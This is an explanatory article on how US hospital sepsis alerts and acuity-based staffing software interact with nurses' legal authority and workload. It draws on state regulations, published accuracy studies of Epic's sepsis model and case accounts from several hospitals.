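# Nurses' authority over algorithmic alerts and acuity scores

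## Who decides what at the bedside

Registered nurses care for hospital patients around the clock and are accountable for that care under their own licences. Many US hospitals now also use software that searches patients' electronic records for signs of danger, such as sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), and software that estimates how much nursing each patient needs and so how many nurses a unit should have. Sometimes a nurse looks at the patient and disagrees with the result. Hospitals generally say the tools only support the nurse's judgment. Many nurses and their unions say that in practice she may be unable to change a score and may face consequences for ignoring it.

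Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, from early 2026, describes a dispute over a sepsis alert a few years ago at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse there, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who runs a unit for a shift and assigns patients to nurses, told him to put the woman in a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's written protocol required. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear a large volume of fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which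 raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. Hart believes this averted a life-threatening complication. The hospital would not comment on the case, but a spokesperson described AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its staff.

### Alerts, risk scores and acuity scores

An alert is a message that software sends to staff when a patient may be at risk, like the flag Hart saw. Many alerts are based on a risk score, a number computed from the patient's record that estimates the chance of an event such as sepsis, deterioration or death. The threshold is the score at which the software sends an alert. If the hospital sets it at 10 percent for sepsis, a patient who scores 12 percent triggers an alert and one who scores 8 percent does not, though the two may look much alike at the bedside.

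Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are developing sepsis. A threshold that produces 100 alerts and catches 40 of the 50 has a positive predictive value of 40 percent. A lower threshold might catch 48 but produce 250 alerts, which reduces the value to about 19 percent. Eight more patients get early attention, but nurses also check 142 more people who do not have sepsis. Whoever picks the threshold therefore also decides how nurses spend their time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false, which would put the value near 50 percent. His estimate is an impression rather than a count, and Kaiser replied that it rigorously tests its tools and leaves decisions to care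 teams.

An acuity score rates how much nursing care a patient needs, and hospitals use it to decide how many nurses a unit gets and which patients each nurse takes. On a surgical ward, a man on continuous bladder irrigation, which keeps a nurse going in and out of the room, should have a higher score than a man who walks to the bathroom and needs a few tablets a day. His nurse should also have fewer other patients. Acuity and risk can differ. A confused patient who needs help with every meal may be in little danger, while someone in the first hours of sepsis may ask for nothing.

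Some of these tools are fixed rules, such as an alert that fires whenever a patient's temperature and heart rate both pass set limits, which any nurse could check by hand. Others are learned from data. Developers use a computer to find which combinations of measurements came before trouble in the records of many past patients, and no nurse can redo that calculation in her head. Unions often call both kinds "AI". *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in the magazine of National Nurses United (NNU), the largest US union of registered nurses, gives the union's definition, which covers any machine-based technology that imitates human intelligence by running large amounts of data through algorithms. The article applies the term to sepsis alerts, acuity systems and automated hand-off reports. A position statement of the American Nurses Association (ANA), the profession's national association,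 also treats AI as a broad category, and *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Stokes, 2022) includes prompts in the electronic record and even nomograms, which are charts for reading off a risk. A nurse facing a bad staffing number may reasonably not care how the software arrived at it, but the difference matters if she wants to dispute the number, because she can at least point to a fixed rule.

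### What takes an order and what does not

Each US state licenses nurses under its own law, and the details vary. In California, where much of the fight over these tools has taken place, *Business and Professions Code section 2725* defines nursing. The California Board of Registered Nursing's *An Explanation of the Scope of RN Practice Including Standardized Procedures* (1995) classifies nursing work by whose decision it requires.

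The bedside nurse, the registered nurse directly responsible for a patient during a shift, does not need permission to examine the patient, to look after the patient's safety, comfort and hygiene, or to decide that a sign or symptom is abnormal. She may then report the abnormality, refer the patient or start emergency procedures. She may not leave the examination to a machine. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Planning and Implementing Patient Care* (1996), a registered nurse must directly assess each patient on every shift and when the patient arrives from another unit, and must record her findings.

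Nurses generally need an order to give drugs or carry out therapies. The order comes from a physician or, within the limits of their own licences, a dentist, podiatrist or clinical psychologist. Hart could judge that the fluids were dangerous for this woman, but he could not prescribe the dopamine.

A protocol can authorise treatment in advance. California's version is the "standardized procedure", which a hospital's administrators, physicians and nurses write together. It allows nurses to do things that would otherwise count as practising medicine. No state board has to approve it beforehand, but it must list what nurses may do and in what circumstances, what training and how much supervision they need, and when they must call the physician at once. This is useful for sepsis, because early treatment is critical and the physician may be busy with another patient.

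Protocols widen what nurses may do, but they can also narrow it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (2020), the federal agency that sets the conditions hospitals must meet to treat Medicare patients, requires all licensed nurses to follow their hospital's policies and procedures. Once a protocol ties fluids to an alert, the permission to give them starts to work as an instruction, and a nurse who holds back has to justify her decision. Under California's statute, the nurse observes the patient, determines that something is abnormal, and then carries out the procedure "based on observed abnormalities". With an alert, the finding comes from the software first, and the nurse examines the patient afterwards, if she has time. Nothing in section 2725 forbids a hospital to work this way, but on its wording an alert does not replace the nurse's own determination.

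The charge nurse decides who does what. Federal rules require a registered nurse to assign each patient's nursing care according to the patient's needs and the skills of the available staff, and California's *Nursing Service Staff* (2003) regulation requires a registered nurse to be present and responsible for care on every unit, every shift. In most hospitals both jobs fall largely to the charge nurse. She can tell a bedside nurse which patient to take and which protocol applies. Her position does not authorize her to write new medical orders, and nurses who carry out her instructions remain responsible for their own actions.

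A worried nurse can also call for help from outside the unit. A rapid-response team, staffed by critical care physicians and nurses in some hospitals and led by nurses in others, comes to patients who are getting worse, usually on general wards. AHRQ, the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, contrasts it with the "code blue" team, which comes only after the heart or breathing has stopped. AHRQ's central principle is that any provider concerned about a patient should be able to summon help. Passing a concern to someone with more authority or other skills is called escalation, and here it doesn't require a score or measurement. *Triggers for emergency team activation* (Chen, Bellomo and Hillman, 2010), a study across several hospitals, found that staff called the team most often because one of them, usually the bedside nurse, was concerned, and less often because of objective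 criteria such as abnormal vital signs. The spread of automated alerts may have changed the mix since then.

### Who decides how many nurses

A nurse has much less individual say over staffing. California requires hospitals to have a patient classification system, which the California Code of Regulations' *Patient Classification System* (1996) defines as a method for setting staffing by unit, patient and shift. The system produces the acuity score, and it must include a way to predict what nursing each patient will need and a way to test whether the predictions are accurate. It works on top of fixed limits of five patients per nurse on a general medical-surgical ward and two in intensive care. Those limits set only the minimum staffing. In *AFL 07-26*, a letter to hospitals, the California Department of Public Health called it "far more important" to heed patients' needs and the classification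 system than the minimum numbers.

The 2003 regulation requires the scoring system to reflect a registered nurse's assessment of the patient, but the head of nursing or a designee writes the staffing plan. No clause lets an individual nurse change a rating she thinks is wrong. Nurses instead have a collective say through a committee that must review the system's reliability at least once a year. At least half its members must be registered nurses who care for patients directly, and the hospital must make any adjustment the review calls for within thirty days. Hospitals must also give interested staff a way to comment. A bedside nurse can delay a bag of fluid in seconds, but if she thinks tonight's score understates her patients' needs, neither the comment process nor the yearly review will bring another nurse before morning.

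### The duty to act for the patient

Nurses who refuse an instruction or protest against a system usually appeal to their duty as the patient's advocate. In California, that duty is set out in section 1443.5 of Title 16, a regulation reproduced in the California Board of Registered Nursing's *Standards of Competent Performance* (1995). The regulation lists six criteria for competence in a registered nurse. Five describe ordinary work such as forming a nursing diagnosis, planning care and supervising subordinates. The sixth is acting as the client's advocate, when circumstances require, by working to improve the client's care and to change decisions or activities that are "against the interests or wishes of the client".

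The regulation does not limit whose decisions it covers. They could be a physician's or a manager's, and there is no evident reason to exempt a hospital's rule about what must be done at a given score. The regulation also requires the nurse to act, so private doubt is not enough. National Nurses United reads it as creating both a duty and a right. The duty is clear, but the right is harder to find because the text sets a standard for nurses without limiting what an employer may do to a nurse who meets it.

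The American Nurses Association's code of ethics, revised in 2025, is not law and does not bind hospitals, but it goes into more detail. Under *Protection of Patient Health and Safety by Acting on Practice Issues*, a nurse who sees a threat to a patient takes it to the responsible manager, escalates as needed, and reports an uncorrected problem to outside bodies such as licensing boards. *Responsibility and Accountability for Nursing Practice* treats technologies as "adjunct to, not replacements for" a nurse's knowledge and skill, so nurses remain accountable even when a system fails, though the institution may share the responsibility. The same passage allows nurses to reject an assignment only on grounds they can defend, such as their competence or the risk to the patient. Nurses therefore cannot excuse harm by pointing to an alert or dismiss alerts because they dislike them. Hart's refusal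 meets this standard because he could point to the catheter.

The American Nurses Association's code, in *Addressing Barriers to Exercising Nursing Practice Authority*, names things that get in nurses' way, including hierarchy, rigid protocols, and AI that an institution adopts without considering the harm it might do.

### Four parts of authority

Hospitals and unions both say that nurses' judgment should prevail, but that general principle leaves most questions about who decides what unanswered. Authority over a score has four parts, and a nurse can have one without the others.

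To challenge a score, a nurse has to know the reasons for it. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Health in Sacramento and a representative of the California Nurses Association (CNA), an NNU affiliate, worked with the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Its notifications flagged changes without specifics. Managers suggested that it could help catch bleeding strokes early. Because Beebe knew what the device measured, she could object that those signs change late in a stroke, well after slurred speech or trouble waking the patient. The hospital dropped the device after a pilot of about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. With many products, nurses cannot find out what the output is based on. Stokes concedes that developers protect much of the software behind health records as trade secrets, and calls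 expectations of transparency "unrealistic".

A nurse also needs somewhere to record that she disagrees with an alert or score. California requires hospitals to keep nurses' assessments, and any advocacy for the patient, permanently in the medical record. But a note in the chart may not change the score. Nurses at Keck Medicine of USC in Los Angeles told Hwang that their old acuity system let them add reasons why a patient belonged in a higher category, and that its replacement, Clairvia, was much less clear about how it classified patients.

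A nurse who disagrees with a score or alert also has to be able to override it, which means acting against it or changing it on her own clinical judgment. Overrides range from withholding a treatment to raising a patient's acuity rating. The Keck nurses demanded to bargain and were preparing a picket when management conceded in a memo that only registered nurses would have the final say on a patient's nursing hours. Allysha Shin, an intensive care nurse there, said it was now up to the nurses to enforce that. At Mitchell's hospital, staff may conclude that an alert is false, but policy requires them to evaluate every alert first, which takes them away from patients they already know to be in danger.

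Finally, nurses need to be able to use this authority without penalty. In *A.B. 2575* (2026), a fact sheet for a California bill, National Nurses United argues that workers may fear discipline, poor performance ratings or a heavier workload if they depart from automated guidance. The fact sheet gives no cases, and the number of nurses who expect such penalties doesn't show how often they happen. Under the ANA's code, nurses must report concerns even though doing so, even properly, "may present substantial risk to the nurse". Only employers, contracts and legislation can reduce that risk.

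## How an alert becomes work for a nurse

Much of the information behind a sepsis alert comes from nurses. For example, a man of 70 arrives at an emergency department with a fever and a cough. The hospital uses a sepsis model from Epic, whose record software had 42 percent of the US acute-care market in 2024, according to TechTarget. A nurse takes his temperature, pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate, notes that he seems a little confused, and enters all of it in his record. She or a colleague draws blood. The inputs to the second version of Epic's model include vital signs, laboratory results, age, diagnoses, medicines given and the assessments that nurses chart, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

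Every 15 minutes the software computes a new score for him between 0 and 100. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk. Each health system picks its own threshold. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) calculated the threshold each of four health systems would need to catch 60 percent of its sepsis cases. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At those thresholds, a score of 30 would trigger an alert for the man at Michigan but not at Emory. In his first hour he may have no usable score, because Epic advises against relying on scores until a complete blood count is back. At Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis cases fell in the period before the count was back.

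If his score passes the threshold at a quarter past three, the alert goes to whichever role the hospital has chosen. In Hart's emergency department, the charge nurse acted on it. In the two pediatric emergency departments studied in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), an on-screen alert interrupts the nurse, and the staff then call a "sepsis huddle". At Duke University Hospital in Durham, North Carolina, the patient's name appears on a tablet that a rapid-response nurse carries.

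Then the protocol takes effect, and federal reporting influences much of what it contains. Since 2015 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services has required hospitals to report how often they comply with a sepsis treatment standard called SEP-1, and it publishes its assessments of hospitals. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that compliance takes dozens of steps in the six hours after staff detect sepsis. The steps in the first three hours include antibiotics, blood cultures and a test for lactate, which can rise when the body isn't getting enough blood. A physician or a standing protocol has to authorize the treatment, but nurses do most of the physical work. They repeat the vital signs, draw the blood, start the fluids, hang the antibiotics, and phone the physician if something changes.

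Even if the physician concludes that the man has pneumonia without sepsis, the nurse has still had to examine him, make the call and document the outcome.

### Where advice becomes a duty

Duke's system, Sepsis Watch, went live in November 2018. Its developers, who have described its rules in detail, never meant it to diagnose patients, and their fact sheet for clinicians warns against using the model to guide or drive treatment. For physicians, its alerts were advice, because the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, got a phone call and decided what to do.

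The nurse had less choice. Her instructions were to call about every patient whom the software put in the high-risk or septic group, even if she had read the chart and thought the score was plainly wrong. She could move a patient off the app's first list only after that conversation. The developers removed an early "snooze" feature, which hid a patient for 12 hours, so that every patient stayed visible. Even when she agreed with the score, she could not diagnose or treat sepsis on her own.

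There is a reasonable argument for requiring nurses to act on alerts they doubt. Duke's clinicians believed that most failures in sepsis care came from poor follow-up, and a hospital that wants to miss no patient can't let each nurse dismiss alerts on her own judgment, because some of them will be real. The drawback is that the hospital trusts a nurse to screen patients but doesn't let her rule any of them out.

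A compulsory phone call is a mild obligation compared with the protocol at St. Rose, which went directly from the alert to intravenous fluids. Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (June 2024) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that nurses at UC Davis Medical Center could not question the Epic model's results without a doctor's approval. If so, the score affected nurses much as an order would, although nobody there called it one.

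### Why hospitals send alerts to nurses

Before Sepsis Watch, Duke used a warning system that put a pop-up in the electronic record of patients who seemed to be deteriorating. For some high-risk patients it fired more than 100 times a day, and staff cancelled 86 percent of the notifications. The designers of Sepsis Watch concluded that people who had learned to click alerts away should not receive more of them, so they had a nurse review the patients on the list and phone the emergency physician, who never saw the app.

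Rapid-response nurses were suited to handling the sepsis alerts because they had critical care experience and already moved around the hospital. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff, et al., 2020) reports that the team set the alert threshold partly by what one nurse could handle, and agreed on a maximum of four high-risk alerts an hour. During a trial run, about 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and about 7 more were at high risk. That is about 21 calls a day, or about ten in a 12-hour shift, for a nurse who also responds to emergencies elsewhere in the hospital.

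At the chosen threshold the model's positive predictive value was 20 percent, so probably only one or two of the seven high-risk patients would develop sepsis. When a nurse reviews the alerts first, the physician gets one considered phone call about a patient instead of a stream of pop-ups. The alerts are no more accurate, and the nurse takes on the work of evaluating them.

### Carrying a score to a physician

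The hard part for Duke's rapid-response nurses turned out to be phoning emergency physicians. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, spent days shadowing and interviewing nurses and emergency physicians at Duke. In the resulting report, *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins argue that a new system breaks existing working relationships and that somebody has to repair them. At Duke, the rapid-response nurses did most of the repairing. They had rarely dealt with emergency physicians before, and now they were phoning senior doctors to suggest that a patient might need treatment, although instructions in a hospital usually go from doctors to nurses.

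In the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, Dina Sarro, who co-led the rapid-response nurses, described the calls to doctors. Some doctors were indifferent and others suspicious. When they asked her why the software had picked out a patient, she had no good answer, because the developers had not built a way to explain its scores. They left this out because sepsis has many causes, the treatment is much the same for all of them, and clinical leaders preferred a more accurate model to one that was easier to understand.

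So when an alert marked a patient as high-risk, the nurses read the chart before calling and built a clinical case that a physician would listen to. They learned which times of day to avoid and how to tell whether a doctor was willing to discuss an alert. Some of the explanations that went around were wrong. One nurse believed the software searched the record for keywords, which it does not do, and one doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. Mark Sendak, one of the project's leaders, said his team changed its training and documentation after hearing from Sarro and other nurses.

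Very little of this work shows up in the project's own figures. The weekly report to Duke's managers and frontline staff gave the number of patients on each list, how long they waited there, and how often staff completed the treatments on time, but not the hours that nurses spent reading charts or on the phone. That omission supports Elish and Watkins's judgment that such work is hidden and undervalued. A hospital that copies Duke's software but doesn't have nurses like Duke's, or doesn't give them time for this work, shouldn't expect the same results.

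Nurses got the process changed. At first, the rapid-response nurse phoned a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message to the bedside nurse. After feedback from staff, the governance committee had the rapid-response nurse call the bedside nurse directly, for example to check that the patient had received antibiotics the physician had already ordered. The change closed a communication gap but gave the bedside nurse another phone call to answer.

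### How many alerts are wrong

In the best-known test of a sepsis model, published in 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan checked the first version of Epic's model against 38,455 hospitalizations there in 2018 and 2019. The model flagged 6,971 of them (18 percent) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, about two-thirds. Its area under the curve was 0.63 in this test, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

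For every 1,000 admissions, the model flags about 181 patients, of whom 22 have sepsis and 159 do not, a positive predictive value of 12 percent. Another 44 patients have sepsis but never trigger an alert. In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that staff would have to evaluate eight people to find one case even if they responded only to the first alert on each patient.

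Evaluating eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis might still be worthwhile if ordinary care had missed every case, but most of the flagged patients with sepsis received antibiotics in time under ordinary care. Only 183 did not, which is about 5 in every 1,000 admissions, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

Epic used the same number in its reply, which Jercich quotes at length in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the model would likely have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed", and that the model's purpose was to find patients who are hard to recognize. It also called the researchers' set-up hypothetical, and said their low threshold suited a rapid-response team that wants to check more patients, while a higher one would suit physicians and ward nurses.

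The first point is fair, since 183 is a lot of people. The second is weaker. The study's threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and Singh later told Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, that Michigan's inpatient wards used 6 and many other institutions used 5 or 6. Raising the threshold would have spared nurses some false alerts, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases and would then have missed more. Part of the dispute was over the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from when clinicians began to treat it. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that his team disagreed with its definition.

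Epic released a second version in 2022 and lets hospitals retrain it on their own patients, but many hospitals still use the first. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organizations still ran the first. In their comparison, the second version did better at every site and every threshold. When both were set to catch 60 percent of cases, the first had a positive predictive value of 7 to 14 percent and the second 13 to 26 percent.

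Two other evaluations came out within months. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version across the Mass General Brigham hospitals in New England without showing clinicians the scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did the same at three Boston-area Tufts Medicine hospitals, using the model as Epic supplies it, before any local retraining. The table converts the published rates into patients per 1,000.

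| Hospitals and version | With sepsis | Flagged | Flagged and with sepsis | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, version 1 | 66 | 181 | 22 | 12% |
| Michigan, version 2 | 41 | 189 | 25 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University, version 2 | 64 | 148 | 38 | 26% |
| Emory, version 2 | 35 | 84 | 21 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland), version 2 | 18 | 54 | 11 | 20% |
| Tufts Medicine, version 2 | 33 | 141 | 20 | 14.5% |
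| Mass General Brigham, version 2 | 29 | 212 | 24 | 11% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The first counts hospitalizations, while the others also include people who visited the emergency department and went home, and the researchers did not all define sepsis the same way. With a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, Dutta and colleagues got a positive predictive value of 11.4 percent under the definition most common in research, but 6.8 percent under one based on the federal SEP-1 measure. No more than about a quarter of the flagged patients had sepsis in any of these tests. The second version catches a larger share of cases, but nurses at Michigan might have about as many flagged patients to check as before.

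Much of this happens because sepsis is uncommon. At Emory the model correctly raised no alert for 94 percent of the patients without sepsis. But those patients outnumbered the ones with sepsis by more than 25 to one, so the 6 percent it wrongly flagged still outnumbered the real cases. Any model for a rare condition has this problem, which better software can reduce but is unlikely to eliminate soon.

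### From patients to interruptions

Counting each patient once understates how many alerts a nurse receives, because the software rescores each patient every 15 minutes. At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each patient once, and 24 when they checked each hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours. Wong and colleagues, using a 12-hour window, estimated that a hospital would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case.

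Muting repeat alerts is the usual remedy, but it can silence correct alerts. Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one, and the model's area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They explain that patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off a false alert early, and the mute then blocks the later, correct one. Wong and colleagues found that the same eight-hour rule cut the number of alerts substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were false. They suggest sorting the true from the false with team huddles or "bedside nurse screens", which would mean more work for nurses.

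Hospitals know little about how much work alerts add, and the evidence on how long a single alert takes is thin. Banner Health, a hospital system based in Phoenix, ran a sepsis alert in 24 hospitals from 2011 to 2013. Staff had to evaluate each flagged patient, override the alert if it was wrong and document that they had done so. BuzzFeed News' *This Algorithm Accidentally Predicted Which Hospital Patients Were Most Likely To Die* puts this at perhaps "just a few minutes", but that is the reporter's wording, not a measurement.

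If each flagged patient takes five minutes of a nurse's time, which is a guess, the first Epic model at Michigan would create about 15 hours of nursing work per 1,000 admissions. It would flag 181 patients, and 13 of those hours would go to people without sepsis. That is about 40 minutes for each case found, and a little over three hours for each one that ordinary care had not treated in time. The estimate leaves out repeat alerts, blood tests on patients who turn out not to need them, and the effect of interrupting one task to start another. If it were complete, many nurses would probably consider the time well spent, especially as the pooled studies in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* link such systems to a lower risk of death.

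A false sepsis alert can still be useful. Only about a quarter of the patients flagged at Banner had sepsis, but the flagged group, roughly a fifth of all patients, accounted for nearly 90 percent of the deaths. A flagged patient was four times as likely as the others to die the next day. Hargobind Khurana, who led the work, said that staff stopped asking only whether a patient had sepsis and began asking whether he was sicker than they had thought. That is a good use of a nurse's few minutes, but it requires a protocol that lets her assess the patient with an open mind instead of going straight from alert to antibiotics and fluids.

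Researchers who have counted alerts have found that a large share of them are repeats. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* covers a pediatric intensive care unit at the University of Michigan, where the system produced 895 automated sepsis alerts on 406 children from November 2019 to January 2020. That was close to ten alerts a day, and 54 percent of them repeated an earlier one.

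The largest count comes from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, applied the same threshold of 6 to scores from Epic's first model at all 24 hospitals, counting at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 cases, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they had cancelled elective surgery and were down to 6,634 patients, but alerts had risen 43 percent to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent. A nurse with five patients would have gone from about one alert every two days to about one every day.

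Nurses at Michigan told managers that this volume had become untenable, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, within a month of its first COVID-19 admission. The count may understate what nurses faced, since it leaves out repeats, and sepsis alerts came on top of all the other alarms. BuzzFeed News, citing a 2013 report by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, reports that several hundred alerts can fire per patient per day and that 85 to 99 percent of them need no intervention.

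The researchers did not test whether the extra alerts were correct, but many may have been, because the patients who remained in hospital were sicker than usual. Even a correct alert takes time to handle, though, and a ward with no spare nurses can do little in response. The Michigan pause is an encouraging example of nurses' authority. No single nurse could switch off the model, but the hospital treated their combined complaints as enough reason to stop it before anyone had published an analysis.

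### The BioButton and Kaiser's monitoring team

Software that monitors patients continuously creates the same kind of work, but there are fewer independent figures on it. UC Davis Health introduced the BioButton, the chest sensor that Melissa Beebe questioned, on its oncology bone marrow transplant unit in 2023 and called it "transformational". Beebe asked for a formal discussion with hospital leaders before the rollout, as her union contract allowed. Nurses wanted to know how the sensor would perform on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to its alerts. Beebe told Scientific American that the leaders had few clear answers and seemed to regard the nurses who asked as resistant to technology.

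The question about response times was a good one, because a nurse who receives an alert without a time limit can't tell whether to respond before or after giving a chemotherapy infusion. If the patient gets worse in the meantime, the delay looks like her fault. Beebe's objection that the sensor would detect bleeding strokes too late was especially important on this unit, whose patients were at particular risk of them.

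Beebe often followed the BioButton's vague alerts and found nothing. She already kept a mental list of patients who worried her, and the device gave her a second list that didn't match it. The hospital said it ended the pilot because the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. Beebe goes further, saying the hospital was finding that nurses caught problems much faster than the device did in the very sick patients it should have helped most. The two explanations are broadly compatible, although neither comes with numbers. The hospital deserves credit for running a comparison and acting on it, but nurses did the extra checking for the year or so that the pilot lasted.

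At Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, a central team monitors patients remotely and sends the alerts. Elven Mitchell, who also serves on the hospital's rapid-response team, estimates that about half are false and says his colleagues have trouble trusting them. Being right half the time would still be much better than the sepsis models, whose positive predictive value is 26 percent at the best site in the table. If his estimate is anywhere near right, the nurses' main problem at Modesto may be less the accuracy of the alerts than the rule that bedside staff must evaluate every one.

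In 2024 a Kaiser spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that its AI tools don't make medical decisions or "replace human assessment". That statement and Mitchell's complaint can both be true. Clinicians at Modesto decide what treatment a patient gets, but the policy determines whether they leave the patient they are with to look at another one.

Patients can be harmed when a nurse leaves them to answer an alert. *Association of Registered Nurse Staffing With Mortality Risk of Medicare Beneficiaries*, a study of a large sample of US hospitals, concluded that nurses' workload is an overlooked part of sepsis treatment. A hospital can add an alert in an afternoon, but the number of nurses available to answer it depends on the staffing plan, which is based on a different score.

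## How charting becomes a staffing number

Hospitals plan staffing by estimating how much nursing each patient will need, adding up the estimates and scheduling staff to match. In many hospitals, software now makes the estimates, largely from what nurses charted on the previous shift.

### From patients to nurses

The usual formula is short:

Nurses needed = total care hours for all patients on the unit ÷ hours in a shift

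A step-down unit takes patients who are too sick for an ordinary ward but don't need intensive care. If it has 24 patients who need an average of five hours of nursing each in a 12-hour shift, it needs 120 hours of nursing, or ten nurses. If eleven are scheduled, the hospital may send one home or to another unit. If nine are scheduled, someone starts phoning to find a tenth. The charge nurse then divides up the patients by how much work they require, so six nurses might take two patients each and the other four take three.

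The hard part is estimating how many hours of care a patient needs. *Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2020) describes the main methods. Timed-task systems list the tasks a patient requires, sometimes more than 200, and give each a number of minutes. Other systems sort patients into a few categories, each with an average care time. Most also add time for work away from the bedside, such as planning care.

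All these methods rely on averages and assume the errors cancel out across a ward. Griffiths and colleagues point out that demand is skewed, because a few patients need far more than the average. If two of the 24 patients get worse and each needs a nurse to themselves, they add 14 hours, which is more than one nurse's shift.

### How three systems do it

*Evaluation of Electronic Health Record–Generated Work Intensity Scores* (Womack, Warren and colleagues, 2021) describes Epic's acuity tool as Oregon Health & Science University set it up in 2018, using the company's recommended rules. Patients get points for items such as assessments, admission or discharge, medicines, risks, help with daily activities, wounds, drains and airways. The software uses medical orders and nurses' charting to work out how often each task comes up. A nurse's own score is the sum of her patients' points. The tool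 updates as nurses chart, whereas older systems made them fill in a separate form.

The points have no unit and no maximum. A nurse's patients totaled 96 points on average in labor and delivery and 554 on the adult medical-surgical ward, but the ward nurses are unlikely to have been working almost six times as hard. To convert points into a number of nurses, a hospital has to decide how many points one nurse can carry in each department. Suppose a ward's patients total 5,500 points. A limit of 550 points per nurse gives ten nurses, and a limit of a little over 610 gives nine. The limit matters as much as the scores, but nurses who dispute an individual score could easily overlook it.

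According to *Clairvia* (2021), a Children's Minnesota guide for charge nurses, Oracle's Clairvia software uses charted observations, intravenous medicines, laboratory results and care plans to rate a child in 16 areas, compared with a healthy child at home. It collects scores every four hours, at 1, 5 and 9 a.m. and p.m. Charge nurses submit their final numbers for the coming shifts at noon, 4 p.m., 8 p.m. and 4:15 a.m. A charge nurse submitting at noon is therefore working from the 9 a.m. scores, and anything charted later that morning first counts at 1 p.m.

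The third system, Optilink, sorts patients into four levels, each with a numerical weight. Upstate Medical University's *Workload Manager- Optilink* (2021), a training presentation from a hospital in Syracuse, New York, gives the example of a unit with 15 patients and an average weight of 1.07. The unit multiplies the two and staffs as if it had about 16 average patients. Upstate sets the levels separately for each unit and expects about two-thirds of patients to come out as average over time. This makes shifts easy to compare, but if a unit's patients all become sicker over several years and the hospital resets the levels to restore the expected spread, the index will return to roughly its original value.

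Hospitals can give the same software very different amounts of influence. At Children's Minnesota, charge nurses and staffing coordinators still set staffing numbers from a matrix and use Clairvia to divide up patients and track trends. Allysha Shin of Keck Medicine of USC told Hwang that after Clairvia arrived, the hospital cut the hours of resource nurses, who help out across a unit, because the system's figures didn't justify them. Her neurological intensive care unit can get six to eight admissions in a shift. When nurses objected, she said, managers replied that they would staff only for the patients already there.

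### When charting falls behind

Cathy Kennedy, a nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Roseville and a president of the California Nurses Association, argues that these systems can make a shortage worse. In a National Nurses United press release, she says scores understate how much care many patients need, so the unit has too few nurses. Those nurses then can't chart in real time, and "a vicious cycle is set in motion", because the next score relies on that charting.

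The step-down unit's patients still need 120 hours of care, but some of that care is missing from the chart when the software calculates the score.

| Care missing from the chart | Hours counted | Nurses requested | Real hours of care per nurse in a 12-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 10 | 12 |
| A tenth | 108 | 9 | 13.3 |
| A fifth | 96 | 8 | 15 |
| Three-tenths | 84 | 7 | 17.1 |

If a tenth of the care is missing from the charts, nine nurses have to do the work of ten. They will put something off, and a nurse with a patient in pain will reasonably put off the charting.

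If nurses always have about a tenth of their charting left to do when the software takes its reading, the unit stays one nurse short on every shift, but the shortage doesn't grow. It becomes a cycle, with the unit moving down the table, only if nine nurses leave more charting unfinished than ten did. That seems likely, but the press release has no measurements of it.

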